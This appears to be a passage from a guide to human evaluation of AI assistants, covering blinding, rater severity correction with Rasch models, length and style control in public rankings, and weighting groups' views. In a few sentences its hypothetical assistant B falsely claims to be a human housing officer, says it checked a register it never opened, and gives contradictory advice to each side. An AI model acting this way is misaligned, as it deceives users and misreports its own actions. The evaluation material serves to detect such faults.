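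Tossing a coin for the side is not quite enough for a small panel. If an evaluator judges ten disputes, there is about a one in nine chance that A will appear on the same side at least eight times. The organiser should put A on the left exactly five times and shuffle the order. This removes the effect of side from the average, but not from each comparison, so a verdict on one dispute is still less reliable than it looks.

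### Separate criteria before an overall verdict

People who like one thing about a reply tend to rate its other qualities more highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. Someone who has not checked the facts may give a fluent reply a good score for accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues found that nine of 19 papers from leading medical journals measured whether answers were correct and complete using rating scales based on evaluators' impressions. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts and judging each one.

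B's reply about the deposit might contain four facts: the landlord cannot charge for ordinary wear, he has to identify any real damage, the tenant can challenge a deduction, and she must do so by a certain date. An evaluator checks each fact against the law. If only the date is wrong, the reply scores three out of four however well it reads, and the organiser can see which fact was wrong.

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a similar structure for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. Managers considering an acquisition, for example, first agree on the few questions that matter most. They then assess each question separately on the evidence, trying not to let one answer influence the next, before they discuss the decision as a whole. They wait until that discussion to use intuition, so that an early impression does not shape how they read the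 evidence.

On the tenancy panel, evaluators would score accuracy, clarity and tone before giving an overall verdict. The verdict need not be the average of the three scores. If a reply gets 1 for accuracy because the deadline it gives has passed, 6 for clarity and 7 for tone, the average is 4.7. An evaluator can reasonably give it 2 overall, since a tenant who relies on it will lose her claim.

Scoring four criteria separately takes longer and makes fatigue worse, because each evaluator must give 80 scores for twenty replies instead of 20. The halo effect also remains if the same person scores accuracy and tone one after the other. The organiser can have evaluators score every reply for accuracy before they start on tone, or give each criterion to different people, which requires a larger panel. She should also give evaluators somewhere to record faults that none of the criteria covers.

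### Scoring alone

Evaluators should not see one another's scores until they have given their own. Eickhoff found that people moved towards other people's verdicts even when the researcher had made those verdicts up. Copying also keeps evaluators' errors from cancelling out when their scores are averaged.

Variance of the average = [1 + (9 − 1) × r] ÷ 9

If the evaluators score independently, r is 0 and their average has a standard deviation of 0.33. If hearing one another raises r to 0.3, the standard deviation increases to 0.61, which is worse than three independent evaluators would achieve.

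Evaluators who work separately cannot correct one another, though one may know, for example, that the law on deposits changed last month. Ben-Moshe's spectators also depend on comparing their reactions. The evaluators can discuss the replies after submitting their scores and then revise the scores, as long as the organiser keeps both versions. If everyone moves towards the most confident speaker and nobody mentions a new fact, the first scores are probably better.

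### Does blinding change the results?

Blinding has been an established principle in medical trials since about 1950, so medicine has far more evidence on its effects than AI evaluation does, but that evidence conflicts.

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected trials in which some assessors knew which treatment patients had received (unblinded) and others did not (blinded). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) summarises their results for outcomes that required judgement. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved, the trials compared the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. A lower odds ratio favours the treatment, and the ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times that from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). If blinded assessors put the odds ratio at 0.80,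 unblinded ones would put it at about 0.51. When assessors used a scale, unblinded ones exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

A later and larger analysis found no such effect. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, including Hróbjartsson, studied 1,153 trials. They used 397 of these to compare blinded with unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes in trials of similar treatments. The ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. If unblinded assessors are biased, the ratio should fall as outcomes become more subjective, but the estimates went from 0.94 for the least subjective to 1.10 for the most, with wide intervals. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* reports a similar result for the harms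 of medicines. Across 858 trials, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 1.00, with a narrower interval of 0.94 to 1.07.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared assessors within the same trial, so differences between trials cannot explain their result. Moustgaard and colleagues compared one set of trials with another, and unblinded trials may differ in other ways. For example, they may admit a wider range of patients and control treatment less closely, which could make the treatment look less effective and hide any exaggeration by assessors. Some blinded assessors may also have worked out which treatment each patient received. But Moustgaard and colleagues point out that confounding would usually be expected to exaggerate the effect of blinding rather than hide it. Trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors, like those Hróbjartsson and colleagues used, are rare, so they may not represent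 trials in general.

Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their result and still recommend blinding where it is feasible, at least until someone repeats their study. This seems right, since the comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, though the larger analysis gives reason to doubt that the bias is usually large. How much blinding matters probably depends on what the assessors hope or expect to find. It would help a panel of A's daily users more than one whose members have never heard of A or B.

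An organiser who scores text can find out whether labels affect her own panel's scores by running a label-swap test that includes a group who see no labels. This costs much less than having two sets of assessors examine the same patients.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin ran a similar test on peer review at a computer science conference in 2017. Each paper went to some reviewers who could see the authors' names and some who could not. Those who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and papers from leading universities and companies. The experiment does not show which group judged more accurately, because a famous author's record, like A's reputation, can be evidence of a paper's quality.

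### Did evaluators guess the source?

Removing a model's name does not help much if evaluators recognise its style. In Aharoni and colleagues' study of moral explanations, participants who knew that one explanation came from a computer identified it more often than chance. Telling two AI models apart may be harder, but someone who has read one model's replies every day for a year may still recognise its style.

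The organiser can test whether evaluators recognise the assistants by showing them some of the replies again and asking which assistant wrote each one. She should wait until all the scores are in, because the question would prompt people to look for clues. If half the replies are A's and half are B's, random guessing would be right in about 100 of 200 cases, so 130 correct answers would suggest that evaluators can sometimes tell the assistants apart.

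Standard error of the share expected by chance = √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points

They were right 65% of the time, which is 15 points, or just over four standard errors, above chance. This is very unlikely to be luck, so the blinding partly failed.

This calculation assumes 200 different replies. If ten evaluators each guessed the source of the same 20 replies and always agreed, there would be only 20 independent guesses. The standard error would be 11 points, and 65% would be only 1.3 standard errors above chance.

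Partial recognition does less damage than a visible name. In the label-swap example, A's name raised a reply's score by 0.6 points. If believing that A wrote a reply has the same effect as seeing the name, the bias that remains is

Remaining bias = effect of the name × (share of A's replies credited to A − share of B's replies credited to A)

If evaluators identify each assistant correctly 65% of the time, the remaining bias is 0.6 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 0.18 points. Blinding has removed 70% of the bias, but the rest is still almost as large as A's real advantage of 0.2. The true figure may be lower, because a guess probably influences evaluators less than a printed name.

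The overall figure can also hide differences between groups. The 130 correct guesses might consist of 80 out of 100 from A's daily users and 50 out of 100 from everyone else. Blinding would then have worked perfectly for people with no attachment to A and poorly for those most likely to favour it. Because the daily users guessed correctly 80% of the time, the name would still have 60% of its full effect on them.

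Evaluators can also guess correctly without recognising anything. If they correctly believe A is better, they will attribute the good replies to A and often be right. To check for this, the organiser can look separately at replies that the housing lawyer scored equally, and ask evaluators why they guessed as they did. A reason like "it always starts with a warning" suggests they recognised a style, unlike "it was the better answer".

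Discarding the scores of everyone who guessed the source correctly would remove many people who were just lucky. Evaluators would reach a 65% success rate if they recognised the source in 60 of the 200 cases and guessed blindly in the other 140, getting 70 of those right. More than half of the 130 correct guesses would then be luck. If blinding has failed for daily users, the organiser can base the comparison on evaluators who use neither assistant, or standardise the telltale phrases and have new evaluators score the edited replies.

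### When evaluators need to know the source

Evaluators can recognise some faults only if they know whether a person or an AI wrote the reply. Suppose B tells a tenant, "In my ten years as a housing officer, I have seen this many times." An editor removing self-references might delete this sentence, which is the worst fault in the reply. Even if the sentence stays in, an evaluator who thinks a person may have written it cannot tell that it is false. The organiser can tell evaluators that every reply comes from an AI model without saying which one. Evaluators can then penalise the false claim without being able to favour A because of its name.

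Other faults lie in the assistant's actions rather than its words. B might tell a tenant that it has checked the register and her deposit is protected. The reply looks helpful, and only the record of B's actions shows that it never opened the register. Evaluators need that record, with the names of the assistant and its tools replaced. Replacing them takes longer than editing a reply, because a long record can identify the system in many places.

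A fault may also appear only across many sessions. B may tell tenants that a scratched floor is ordinary wear and tell landlords that it is damage. Each reply might get a 5 by itself, and an evaluator who sees them unlinked will never notice the contradiction. The organiser has to group the sessions under a code such as "System 1". But a code can acquire a reputation, like a name, so an evaluator who was impressed by System 1's first five sessions may excuse a fault in its sixth. It is therefore better to have evaluators first score single replies with no code, and then judge the grouped sessions for consistency.

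Sometimes an assistant's name is relevant. A housing charity deciding which assistant to recommend should consider how each developer handles private information and how quickly it corrects mistakes. Evaluators can score the replies blind, submit those scores, and then learn the names and make a recommendation. Anyone whose preference changes after learning the names should say which fact changed it. For example, a landlord might now prefer assistant B because its developer deletes conversations after 30 days, which others can check. If he says only that he has always trusted assistant A, the charity should rely on his blind scores.

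## Adjusting scores for severity and style

Blinding and shuffling don't correct for an evaluator who scores everything harshly. If harsh evaluators score more of B's replies than A's, B will look worse than it is. The organiser can adjust for this afterwards if she can compare the evaluators with one another. She can also estimate how much a reply's score gained from its length or formatting, and subtract that.

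### A correction by hand

Suppose evaluators P, Q and R all score the same anchor items, which are replies that neither A nor B wrote. P's scores average 5.5, Q's 4.5 and R's 5.0. The panel's average is 5.0, so P is half a point more lenient than average and Q is half a point more severe. P and R then score A's replies to some tenancy requests, while Q and R score B's replies to the same requests.

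| | P | Q | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 5.6 | | 5.0 | 5.30 |
| B, original scores | | 4.9 | 5.2 | 5.05 |
| A, after removing severity | 5.1 | | 5.0 | 5.05 |
| B, after removing severity | | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.30 |

Assistant A led by 0.25 points only because its evaluator was lenient and B's was severe. After the correction, B leads by 0.25 points. Evaluator R scored both assistants and also rated B 0.2 points higher.

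The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the anchor items measure each evaluator's severity. Suppose the noise in one evaluator's scores has a standard deviation of 0.8. With ten anchor items, uncertainty about P's and Q's severity alone adds a 95% margin of ±0.35 to the gap between A and B, which is larger than B's lead. Forty anchor items would reduce the margin to ±0.18.

Subtracting a constant also works badly near the ends of the scale. If P gives a reply a 7, the correction lowers the score to 6.5, though P might have scored the reply above 7 if the scale had gone higher.

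A fourth evaluator, S, also averages 5.0 on the anchor items but rarely goes below 4 or above 6. S's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1.2 for the rest of the panel, so a 5.6 from S is one standard deviation above average, as is a 6.2 from anyone else. Specialists in testing call this habit "centrality" and its opposite, favouring the ends of the scale, "extremity". The organiser could stretch S's scores by hand, but it is easier to estimate all the adjustments together when there are many evaluators, several criteria and missing scores.

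### The many-facet Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed a model that separates a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the test questions. In 1989, J. M. Linacre extended it to tests marked by people, so that it could also separate out each marker's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply this many-facet Rasch model to the output of AI systems:

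ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Pₖ is the probability that an evaluator gives a reply the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. The left side is the logarithm of the odds between these two scores. The terms on the right are as follows.

- θ is the quality of the reply.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If replies earn a 7 for politeness more easily than for legal accuracy, accuracy has the higher δ.
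- ρ is the evaluator's severity.
- τₖ is the threshold between the scores k − 1 and k. Each evaluator has their own thresholds, which allows the model to describe how they use the scale. S's threshold for a 7 is very high and S's threshold for a 4 is very low, so most of S's scores are 4, 5 or 6.

Suppose B's reply has a quality of 1.0, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.2, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 0.3 for both P and Q. If Q's severity is 0.5, the right side is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, so Q is equally likely to give a 5 or a 6. If P's severity is −0.5, the right side is 1.0, so P is about 2.7 times as likely to give a 6 as a 5. In practice, the organiser knows only the scores, so software finds the values of all the terms that best fit those scores. The resulting θ is an estimate of quality adjusted for who did the scoring.

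The software can separate an evaluator's severity from the quality of the replies only if the evaluators overlap. Suppose evaluator P scores only A's replies, evaluator Q scores only B's, and there are no anchor items. If A's scores are higher, A may be better or P may be more lenient. Adding 1 to the quality of all A's replies and 1 to P's severity leaves the probability of every score unchanged, so no amount of data collected this way could show which explanation is right.

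Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say that three to five evaluators per output is common but not enough by itself. If one group of five scores all of A's replies and another group scores all of B's, the problem remains. A single person who scores both, like R, links the groups, but the comparison then depends entirely on that person. Anchor items let the other evaluators' scores contribute too.

### Checking how evaluators use the scale

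A many-facet Rasch model can also reveal problems that a measure of agreement would miss. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used one to study how nine AI models answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. Most questions had five possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The thresholds between answers should rise in order, because moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should take a more hateful comment than moving from "neutral" to "agree".

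For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758 (1 is perfect agreement), but they did not use its answers as five steps on one scale. People also had trouble with the genocide question, and the original dataset's creators had reduced its five answers to two.

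On the tenancy panel, the threshold between 3 and 4 might be higher than that between 4 and 5. In that case, 4 would never be the most likely score, whatever the reply's quality. The organiser could merge 4 with a neighbouring score, or find out whether evaluators understand what it means.

Sachdeva and Boudol also found that an AI evaluator's severity can change with the model. Among 33 models, those that did better on an index of general capability tended to label a comment hateful only on stronger evidence (correlation of 0.52). An organiser who upgrades her AI evaluator halfway through a project should therefore have the new model score the anchor items before comparing its scores with the old model's.

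### Reanalysing scores for nineteen summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the correction on a dataset OpenAI published with its research on training models to summarise text. Fifteen trained evaluators gave 6,312 ratings of summaries of news articles. The summaries came from 19 sources, 17 of them AI systems. The other two were human-written summaries and the first three sentences of each article. The evaluators scored coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality from 1 to 7.

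The researchers measured agreement on the 371 summaries that at least two evaluators had scored. They used weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from .31 for coherence to .50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because the evaluators gave so many 7s. Two evaluators gave the same score for factual accuracy 68.5% of the time, but they would often agree by chance when 7 is so common.

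The evaluators also differed consistently. Three tended to be lenient and three severe, and one of the severe ones mostly kept to the middle of the scale. By average score, the best AI system was T5, a model trained on example summaries. Another system trained on examples came second, and one trained on human preferences came third. After the researchers corrected for severity and scale use, the third-placed system and a smaller one trained in a similar way moved ahead of all the other AI systems and the human-written summaries. The evaluators who had scored the third-placed system were severe, and they included the one who kept to the middle of the scale.

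Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the original averages misrepresented the systems, but there is reason to doubt that the new ranking is more accurate. Most evaluators who scored an article scored all 19 summaries of it. A harsh evaluator would therefore lower every system's average by about the same amount, so correcting for severity should hardly change the order. The change in ranking may instead come from differences in how evaluators used the scale, gaps in the data or noise.

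Noise is a serious possibility, because many summaries had scores from only one evaluator and some estimates of how evaluators used the scale rest on few scores. The researchers also fitted the model separately to each system because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. A ranking across separate fits depends on how each fit sets its zero point. If each fit set zero at its own evaluators' average severity, for example, the model would not correct for one system having harsher evaluators than another.

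The same evaluator could also appear severe towards one system and lenient towards another. This may be noise or bias against some systems, or the evaluator may have noticed faults that others missed. The researchers did not check the new ranking against an independent standard, and they describe their results as a proof of concept. To check it, new evaluators could compare summaries from T5 and the new leader side by side, while an expert checks the facts. Without such a check, the reanalysis is evidence that a ranking can depend on how researchers treat evaluators' habits, but not that the corrected ranking is better.

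### When severity depends on the reply

A landlord might score replies that help tenants a point too low and replies that help landlords a point too high. If he scores equal numbers of each, his average severity is zero, so correcting for it leaves his partiality unchanged. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions of the model assume an evaluator's severity is the same for every subject and unaffected by the order in which subjects appear. The second assumption is also doubtful, since Thomas and colleagues found that workers' scores rose as a session went on.

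The organiser can let each evaluator's severity vary with the type of reply by adding a term for each combination of the two. The landlord would then have one severity for replies that help tenants and another for those that help landlords. Sachdeva and Boudol used this approach and found that an AI model's severity depended on the group a comment targeted.

Estimating each added term requires more scores, so the organiser may have to estimate one term for landlords as a group rather than one for each landlord. A group term would show how much landlords' scores differ from tenants', but not which group is right. She would still need a method of combining the two groups' scores that takes account of viewpoints.

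### A confident tone can hide errors

Evaluators who are equally severe can still all be influenced by a reply's style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) studied the effect of a confident tone by giving AI models hidden instructions to write with authority or to sound cautious and uncertain. Other instructions varied how complex the language was. Workers recruited online marked errors in the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves.

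The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and fewer replies that misrepresented the request. Both gaps, in percentage points, were more than twice as large for assertive replies as for cautious ones. The researchers acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for, but their checks were probably more careful than those of workers paid to judge many replies.

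Assertiveness also correlated at .68 with a separate group of workers' scores for overall quality. This does not show that the tone caused the higher scores, because models told to sound cautious also refused far more requests (24% compared with 3.5%), and the workers may have given low scores to the refusals rather than to the caution. The models date from 2023, so these effects may differ in size for current models.

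If B tells a tenant that she has 14 days to challenge a deduction when she has 28, its confident tone may stop evaluators from checking. A statistical correction could lower B's average score to allow for its tone, but it would not identify this reply as wrong. Having someone look up the deadline is a better way to judge factual accuracy. Corrections for style are more useful for overall preferences, where there is no answer to look up.

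### How regression removes the effect of length

Suppose tenants compare A's and B's replies, and B wins 60% of the time. B's replies are typically 300 words long and A's 200. The organiser wants to know how often B would win if both sets of replies were the same length.

Log-odds that B wins = ability of B − ability of A + γ × (length of B − length of A) ÷ (length of B + length of A)

Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which many rankings use to turn comparisons into ratings. The coefficient γ measures how strongly people favour longer replies. The software estimates it by comparing requests where B's reply is much longer than A's with requests where the two are about the same length. If B wins more often when its reply is much longer, γ is positive.

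Suppose γ is 1.5. The typical length difference is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.2, so length contributes 0.3 to the log-odds. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, which leaves 0.11 for ability. With replies of equal length, B would win about 53% of the time.

If B's replies were always exactly 50% longer than A's, the organiser could not estimate γ from these comparisons, because she could not separate a preference for length from a preference for B. In the same way, she could not separate P's leniency from A's quality when P scored only A.

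In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) applied this kind of correction to a benchmark in which an AI evaluator compares a model's replies to 805 requests with those of a fixed reference model. They fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the request, then set the length term to zero and recalculated how often the model would win.

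The correction was tested by telling models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows how this changed the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Model | Concise, original | Detailed, original | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 preview) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |

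The correction removed most of the difference for GPT-4 and nearly all of it for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by writing more. It also brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to the one based on votes at Chatbot Arena (now Arena), raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07). This improvement suggests that the AI evaluator had favoured length more than people did. It doesn't show that people judge length correctly, because voters at Chatbot Arena also tended to prefer longer replies.

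Developers could try to exploit such a correction. If a model shortened its replies whenever it was doing badly, the regression might attribute its defeats to length and raise its score. Dubois and colleagues therefore added a mild penalty on large length effects, so that the regression attributes such defeats to the model first.

### Style control in public rankings

LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction for its ranking in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes a regression that includes response length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With all four controlled, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

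In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the analysis to emoji and emotional tone. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, the strongest formatting feature. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a negative tone −0.043, while emoji had almost no effect. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this win rate is not adjusted for which models wrote them.

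Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes another public ranking, compiled by interrupting ordinary chats to ask users to compare two replies. A reply 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought.

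Rankings can depend on which features the organiser chooses to control for. In Scale AI's ranking, correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from joint second to seventh, while correcting for length alone, or for all the features together, moved it to third. Correcting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth, but correcting for all the features moved it only to eighth.

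Arena now publishes its rankings for text, image input, web search and documents both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two random models. These votes showed two further biases. Voters favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured models from the same organisation as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. Its changelog up to late October 2026 lists no later change to these corrections.

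The preference for models from the same organisation seems to come from familiarity, since someone who has been using one of a developer's models may find the developer's other models easier to follow. But a similar model may also continue the conversation better, and Arena's correction removes that advantage along with the effect of familiarity.

### Length can be a real merit

The strongest doubt about these corrections is that they may remove credit a model deserves. Suppose B's replies are longer because B drafts letters for tenants to send, and tenants prefer B because of the letters. The regression attributes this preference to length, so the fall from 60% to 53% takes away credit that B deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality in ways their analysis cannot detect. They give the example of a step-by-step explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning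 question both longer and better.

The AlpacaEval results may include cases like this. After the correction, GPT-4 still won fewer comparisons when told to be concise than when told to be detailed. The correction may have been incomplete, or the short replies may have left out something useful.

The organiser can reduce the uncertainty by recording what makes replies long. If she adds a term for whether a reply contains a usable letter, the length coefficient will no longer include the letter's effect, and B will keep its credit for the letter when she subtracts the effect of length. But she can only do this for merits she thought of in advance.

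An experiment would be better evidence. An editor could shorten each of B's replies by cutting repetition while keeping all the advice. The organiser would then randomly assign each evaluator the original or the shortened version to compare with A's reply. If B wins 60% of the time with the original versions and 58% with the shortened ones, padding adds only two percentage points to its win rate. Li and colleagues had only records of votes, so they planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

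As with blinding, what should count towards a score depends on its purpose. If the purpose is unclear, the organiser should publish the ranking with and without the adjustment, as Arena does. If model A leads in one version and model B in the other, readers will know that the choice between them depends on how much they value length.

### A bias that every evaluator shares

After the correction for severity, B led A by 5.30 to 5.05. If P, Q and R all use A every day, and familiarity leads each of them to score its replies 0.5 too high, then A should have scored 4.55 and B's real lead is 0.75 rather than 0.25. Comparing the evaluators' scores for the same replies cannot reveal this bias, because all three share it.

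Corrected score for A = quality of A + shared bias towards A

Both terms on the right are the same for all three evaluators, so their scores depend only on the sum. If A's quality were 4.55 and the bias were 0.5, the scores would be exactly the same as if A's quality were 5.05 and there were no bias. The anchor items do not help, because neither A nor B wrote them. Including some of A's replies among them would not help either, since all three evaluators would overrate those replies equally. The Rasch model has the same problem. It would include the extra half-point in θ, the quality of A's replies, and fit the scores just as well.

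A regression can detect a shared preference for length because some of A's replies are longer than others. Arena could likewise detect the advantage of models from the same organisation because its voters had been talking to different models. But when every evaluator favours A itself, there is no variation to separate the bias from A's quality. If the panel includes people who use B or neither assistant, the organiser can see whether A's users score it higher. If they do, they may be overrating A or noticing merits that others miss.

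To settle the matter, the organiser needs information beyond the panel's ordinary scores. For legal accuracy, the housing lawyer could score 40 replies from each assistant without knowing which wrote them. If the panel's corrected scores are on average 0.5 above the lawyer's for A and equal to them for B, the panel is biased towards A by 0.5, and she can subtract that from A's accuracy scores. The same correction may not apply to tone, where there may be no right answer to compare with.

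To adjust for tone, she could have the panel score replies with the names hidden and the layouts made uniform. If A's lead over B then falls by 0.5, the names and layouts accounted for that much of it, though she would have to check that the new layout had not made A's advice harder to follow. This method also cannot remove a bias towards the advice itself. If years of using A have convinced the whole panel that tenants should always try to settle out of court, they will still favour A when it recommends this.

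## Combining judgements from different viewpoints

Tenants and landlords may still disagree after the organiser has hidden the names, balanced the order and corrected for severity. She needs to know why their scores differ before she combines them. If the scoring guide confused people, she should rewrite it. If the two groups want different things from an assistant, a single score will hide that difference, which readers need to know about.

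### Unclear instructions or different values?

Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot before the main evaluation. For each disagreement, the organiser asks whether someone made a mistake, whether the guide was ambiguous, or whether the question depends on personal judgement. She corrects what she can and tests the new version.

Suppose four tenants and four landlords score B's advice to write one more letter about the broken heating. In each group, two people give it a 2 and two give it a 6. Their reasons show that the high scorers judged how well B worded the letter, while the low scorers judged whether it would get the heating back on. The guide had asked only about "quality". When the organiser asks about the wording and the plan separately, the scores for wording converge, but tenants give the plan an average of 3 and landlords give it an average of 6. Both groups expect the letter to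 take another week to work, but they disagree about whether a tenant should have to wait that long, and rewording the questions can't resolve that disagreement.

Two groups may give different scores because they understand a term differently, even if they share the same values. Landlords may know "reasonable notice" as a legal term, for example, while tenants take it in its everyday sense. People within each group can also disagree over values while the two groups' average scores are equal. The organiser therefore needs people's reasons as well as their scores.

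Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how much the result depends on what the judges are asked. They compared two filters for keeping controversial questions away from a company's AI assistant. Out of 7,795 questions, the stricter filter blocked 988 that the other let through. Eighty people then judged whether 50 of these called for an opinion or a value judgement. There was little agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21), but most answers leaned towards "yes", so Kraus and Kroll chose the stricter filter. However, they had not asked whether the assistant should refuse to answer these questions, and someone could say yes to the question they did ask without thinking the assistant should refuse.

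### Keeping a record of who judged what

An organiser who keeps only average scores cannot later look for patterns in how evaluators disagree. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training AI models, at first included only the mean of five people's scores for each reply. Its makers later released the individual scores. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends this practice because differences in preference can reflect different values rather than mistakes.

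*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) recorded each evaluator's age group, gender and ethnicity along with their verdicts. In one part of the dataset, all 123 evaluators judged the same conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 evaluators for poor work, such as rating suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that it is still hard to tell sincere disagreement from noise. Someone who answers quickly may be careless or may find the case obvious.

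Even a full record of people's judgements shows only the disagreements that the replies they compared could reveal. The PRISM dataset (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) has demographically balanced participants and focuses on conversations about values, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that its replies are too similar to show what people want. They had 15,000 people in five countries choose between replies that reflected different values, and compared the choices with what 21 AI models wrote by default. The models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four replies from one model included one with traditional values only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model for four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

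Community Alignment, a successor built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons. People gave written reasons for 44% of their judgements, and at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies. The tenancy organiser faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If A and B both tell the tenant to compromise, tenants and landlords may give them similar scores, and she won't learn that many tenants wanted advice on going to a tribunal.

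### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a panel has 32 tenants and eight landlords. They score two replies to the tenant whose landlord wants to keep her deposit for repainting. Reply X tells her that she owes nothing for ordinary wear and should demand the full deposit. Reply Y suggests that she offer to pay half the cost. Tenants give X an average of 6 and landlords give it 2. Both groups give Y a 5.

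| Rule | Reply X | Reply Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 5.2 | 5.0 | X |
| Equal weight for each group | 4.0 | 5.0 | Y |
| Jury of ten tenants and two landlords | 5.3 | 5.0 | X |
| Jury of eight tenants and four landlords | 4.7 | 5.0 | Y |
| Separate reporting (tenants, landlords) | 6 and 2 | 5 and 5 | No single answer |
| Bridging score, with the midpoint halfway between the groups | −0.5 | +0.5 | Y |

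The plain average counts each person once. It suits an organiser who wants to know how satisfied people are overall, if the panel matches the people the advice affects. If four-fifths of the panel are tenants only because tenants were easier to recruit, the 5.2 doesn't measure overall satisfaction.

Giving each group equal weight stops the larger one from dominating because it has more people, but makes the result less certain. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% margin for one reply is ±0.37 with the plain average and ±0.46 with equal weights, because eight people now determine half the result. The organiser also has to decide what counts as a group. If she treats tenants with and without a lease as two groups, X rises from 4.0 to 4.7. If she instead splits the landlords into those with one flat and those with several, it falls to 3.3. She should therefore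 choose the groups before she sees the scores.

Reporting the groups separately avoids these choices about weight and shows readers that people disagree about X. This is enough for someone who wants to understand the two replies. But a developer who must train a model towards one of them still needs a way to choose. The landlords' average alone has a margin of ±0.83.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the choice of weights explicit. Developers usually give each training example the label that most evaluators chose, so a model learns the largest group's opinion. A classifier that identifies toxic comments scored 0.95 against these majority labels (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its score fell to 0.73 when the test took account of labels from people outside the majority.

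In jury learning, the person in charge chooses the makeup of the jury, for example six tenants and six landlords. A model trained on each evaluator's past labels predicts how that evaluator would judge a new item. The software randomly draws evaluators who fit the chosen makeup, averages their predicted verdicts, repeats this with new draws, and takes the median of the averages. It can also find the smallest change in makeup that would reverse the decision. For replies X and Y, X wins a jury of twelve only if tenants hold at least ten seats.

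Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the make-up of juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors in the original dataset, and changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model.

This is good evidence that the choice of jury matters, but without an independent standard it doesn't show that the changed classifications were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions. Someone who recently arrived from abroad may judge a demand for six months' rent very differently from the tenants whose data trained the model, and adding a seat for her on the jury does not supply the missing data. An organiser with a real panel can avoid this problem by applying the same weights to the panel's actual scores.

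### How bridging learns people's viewpoints

These rules require the organiser to know which groups matter, but a bridging score can work without that knowledge. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch on Twitter. Contributors write notes that correct misleading posts, others rate the notes as helpful or not, and the public sees a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

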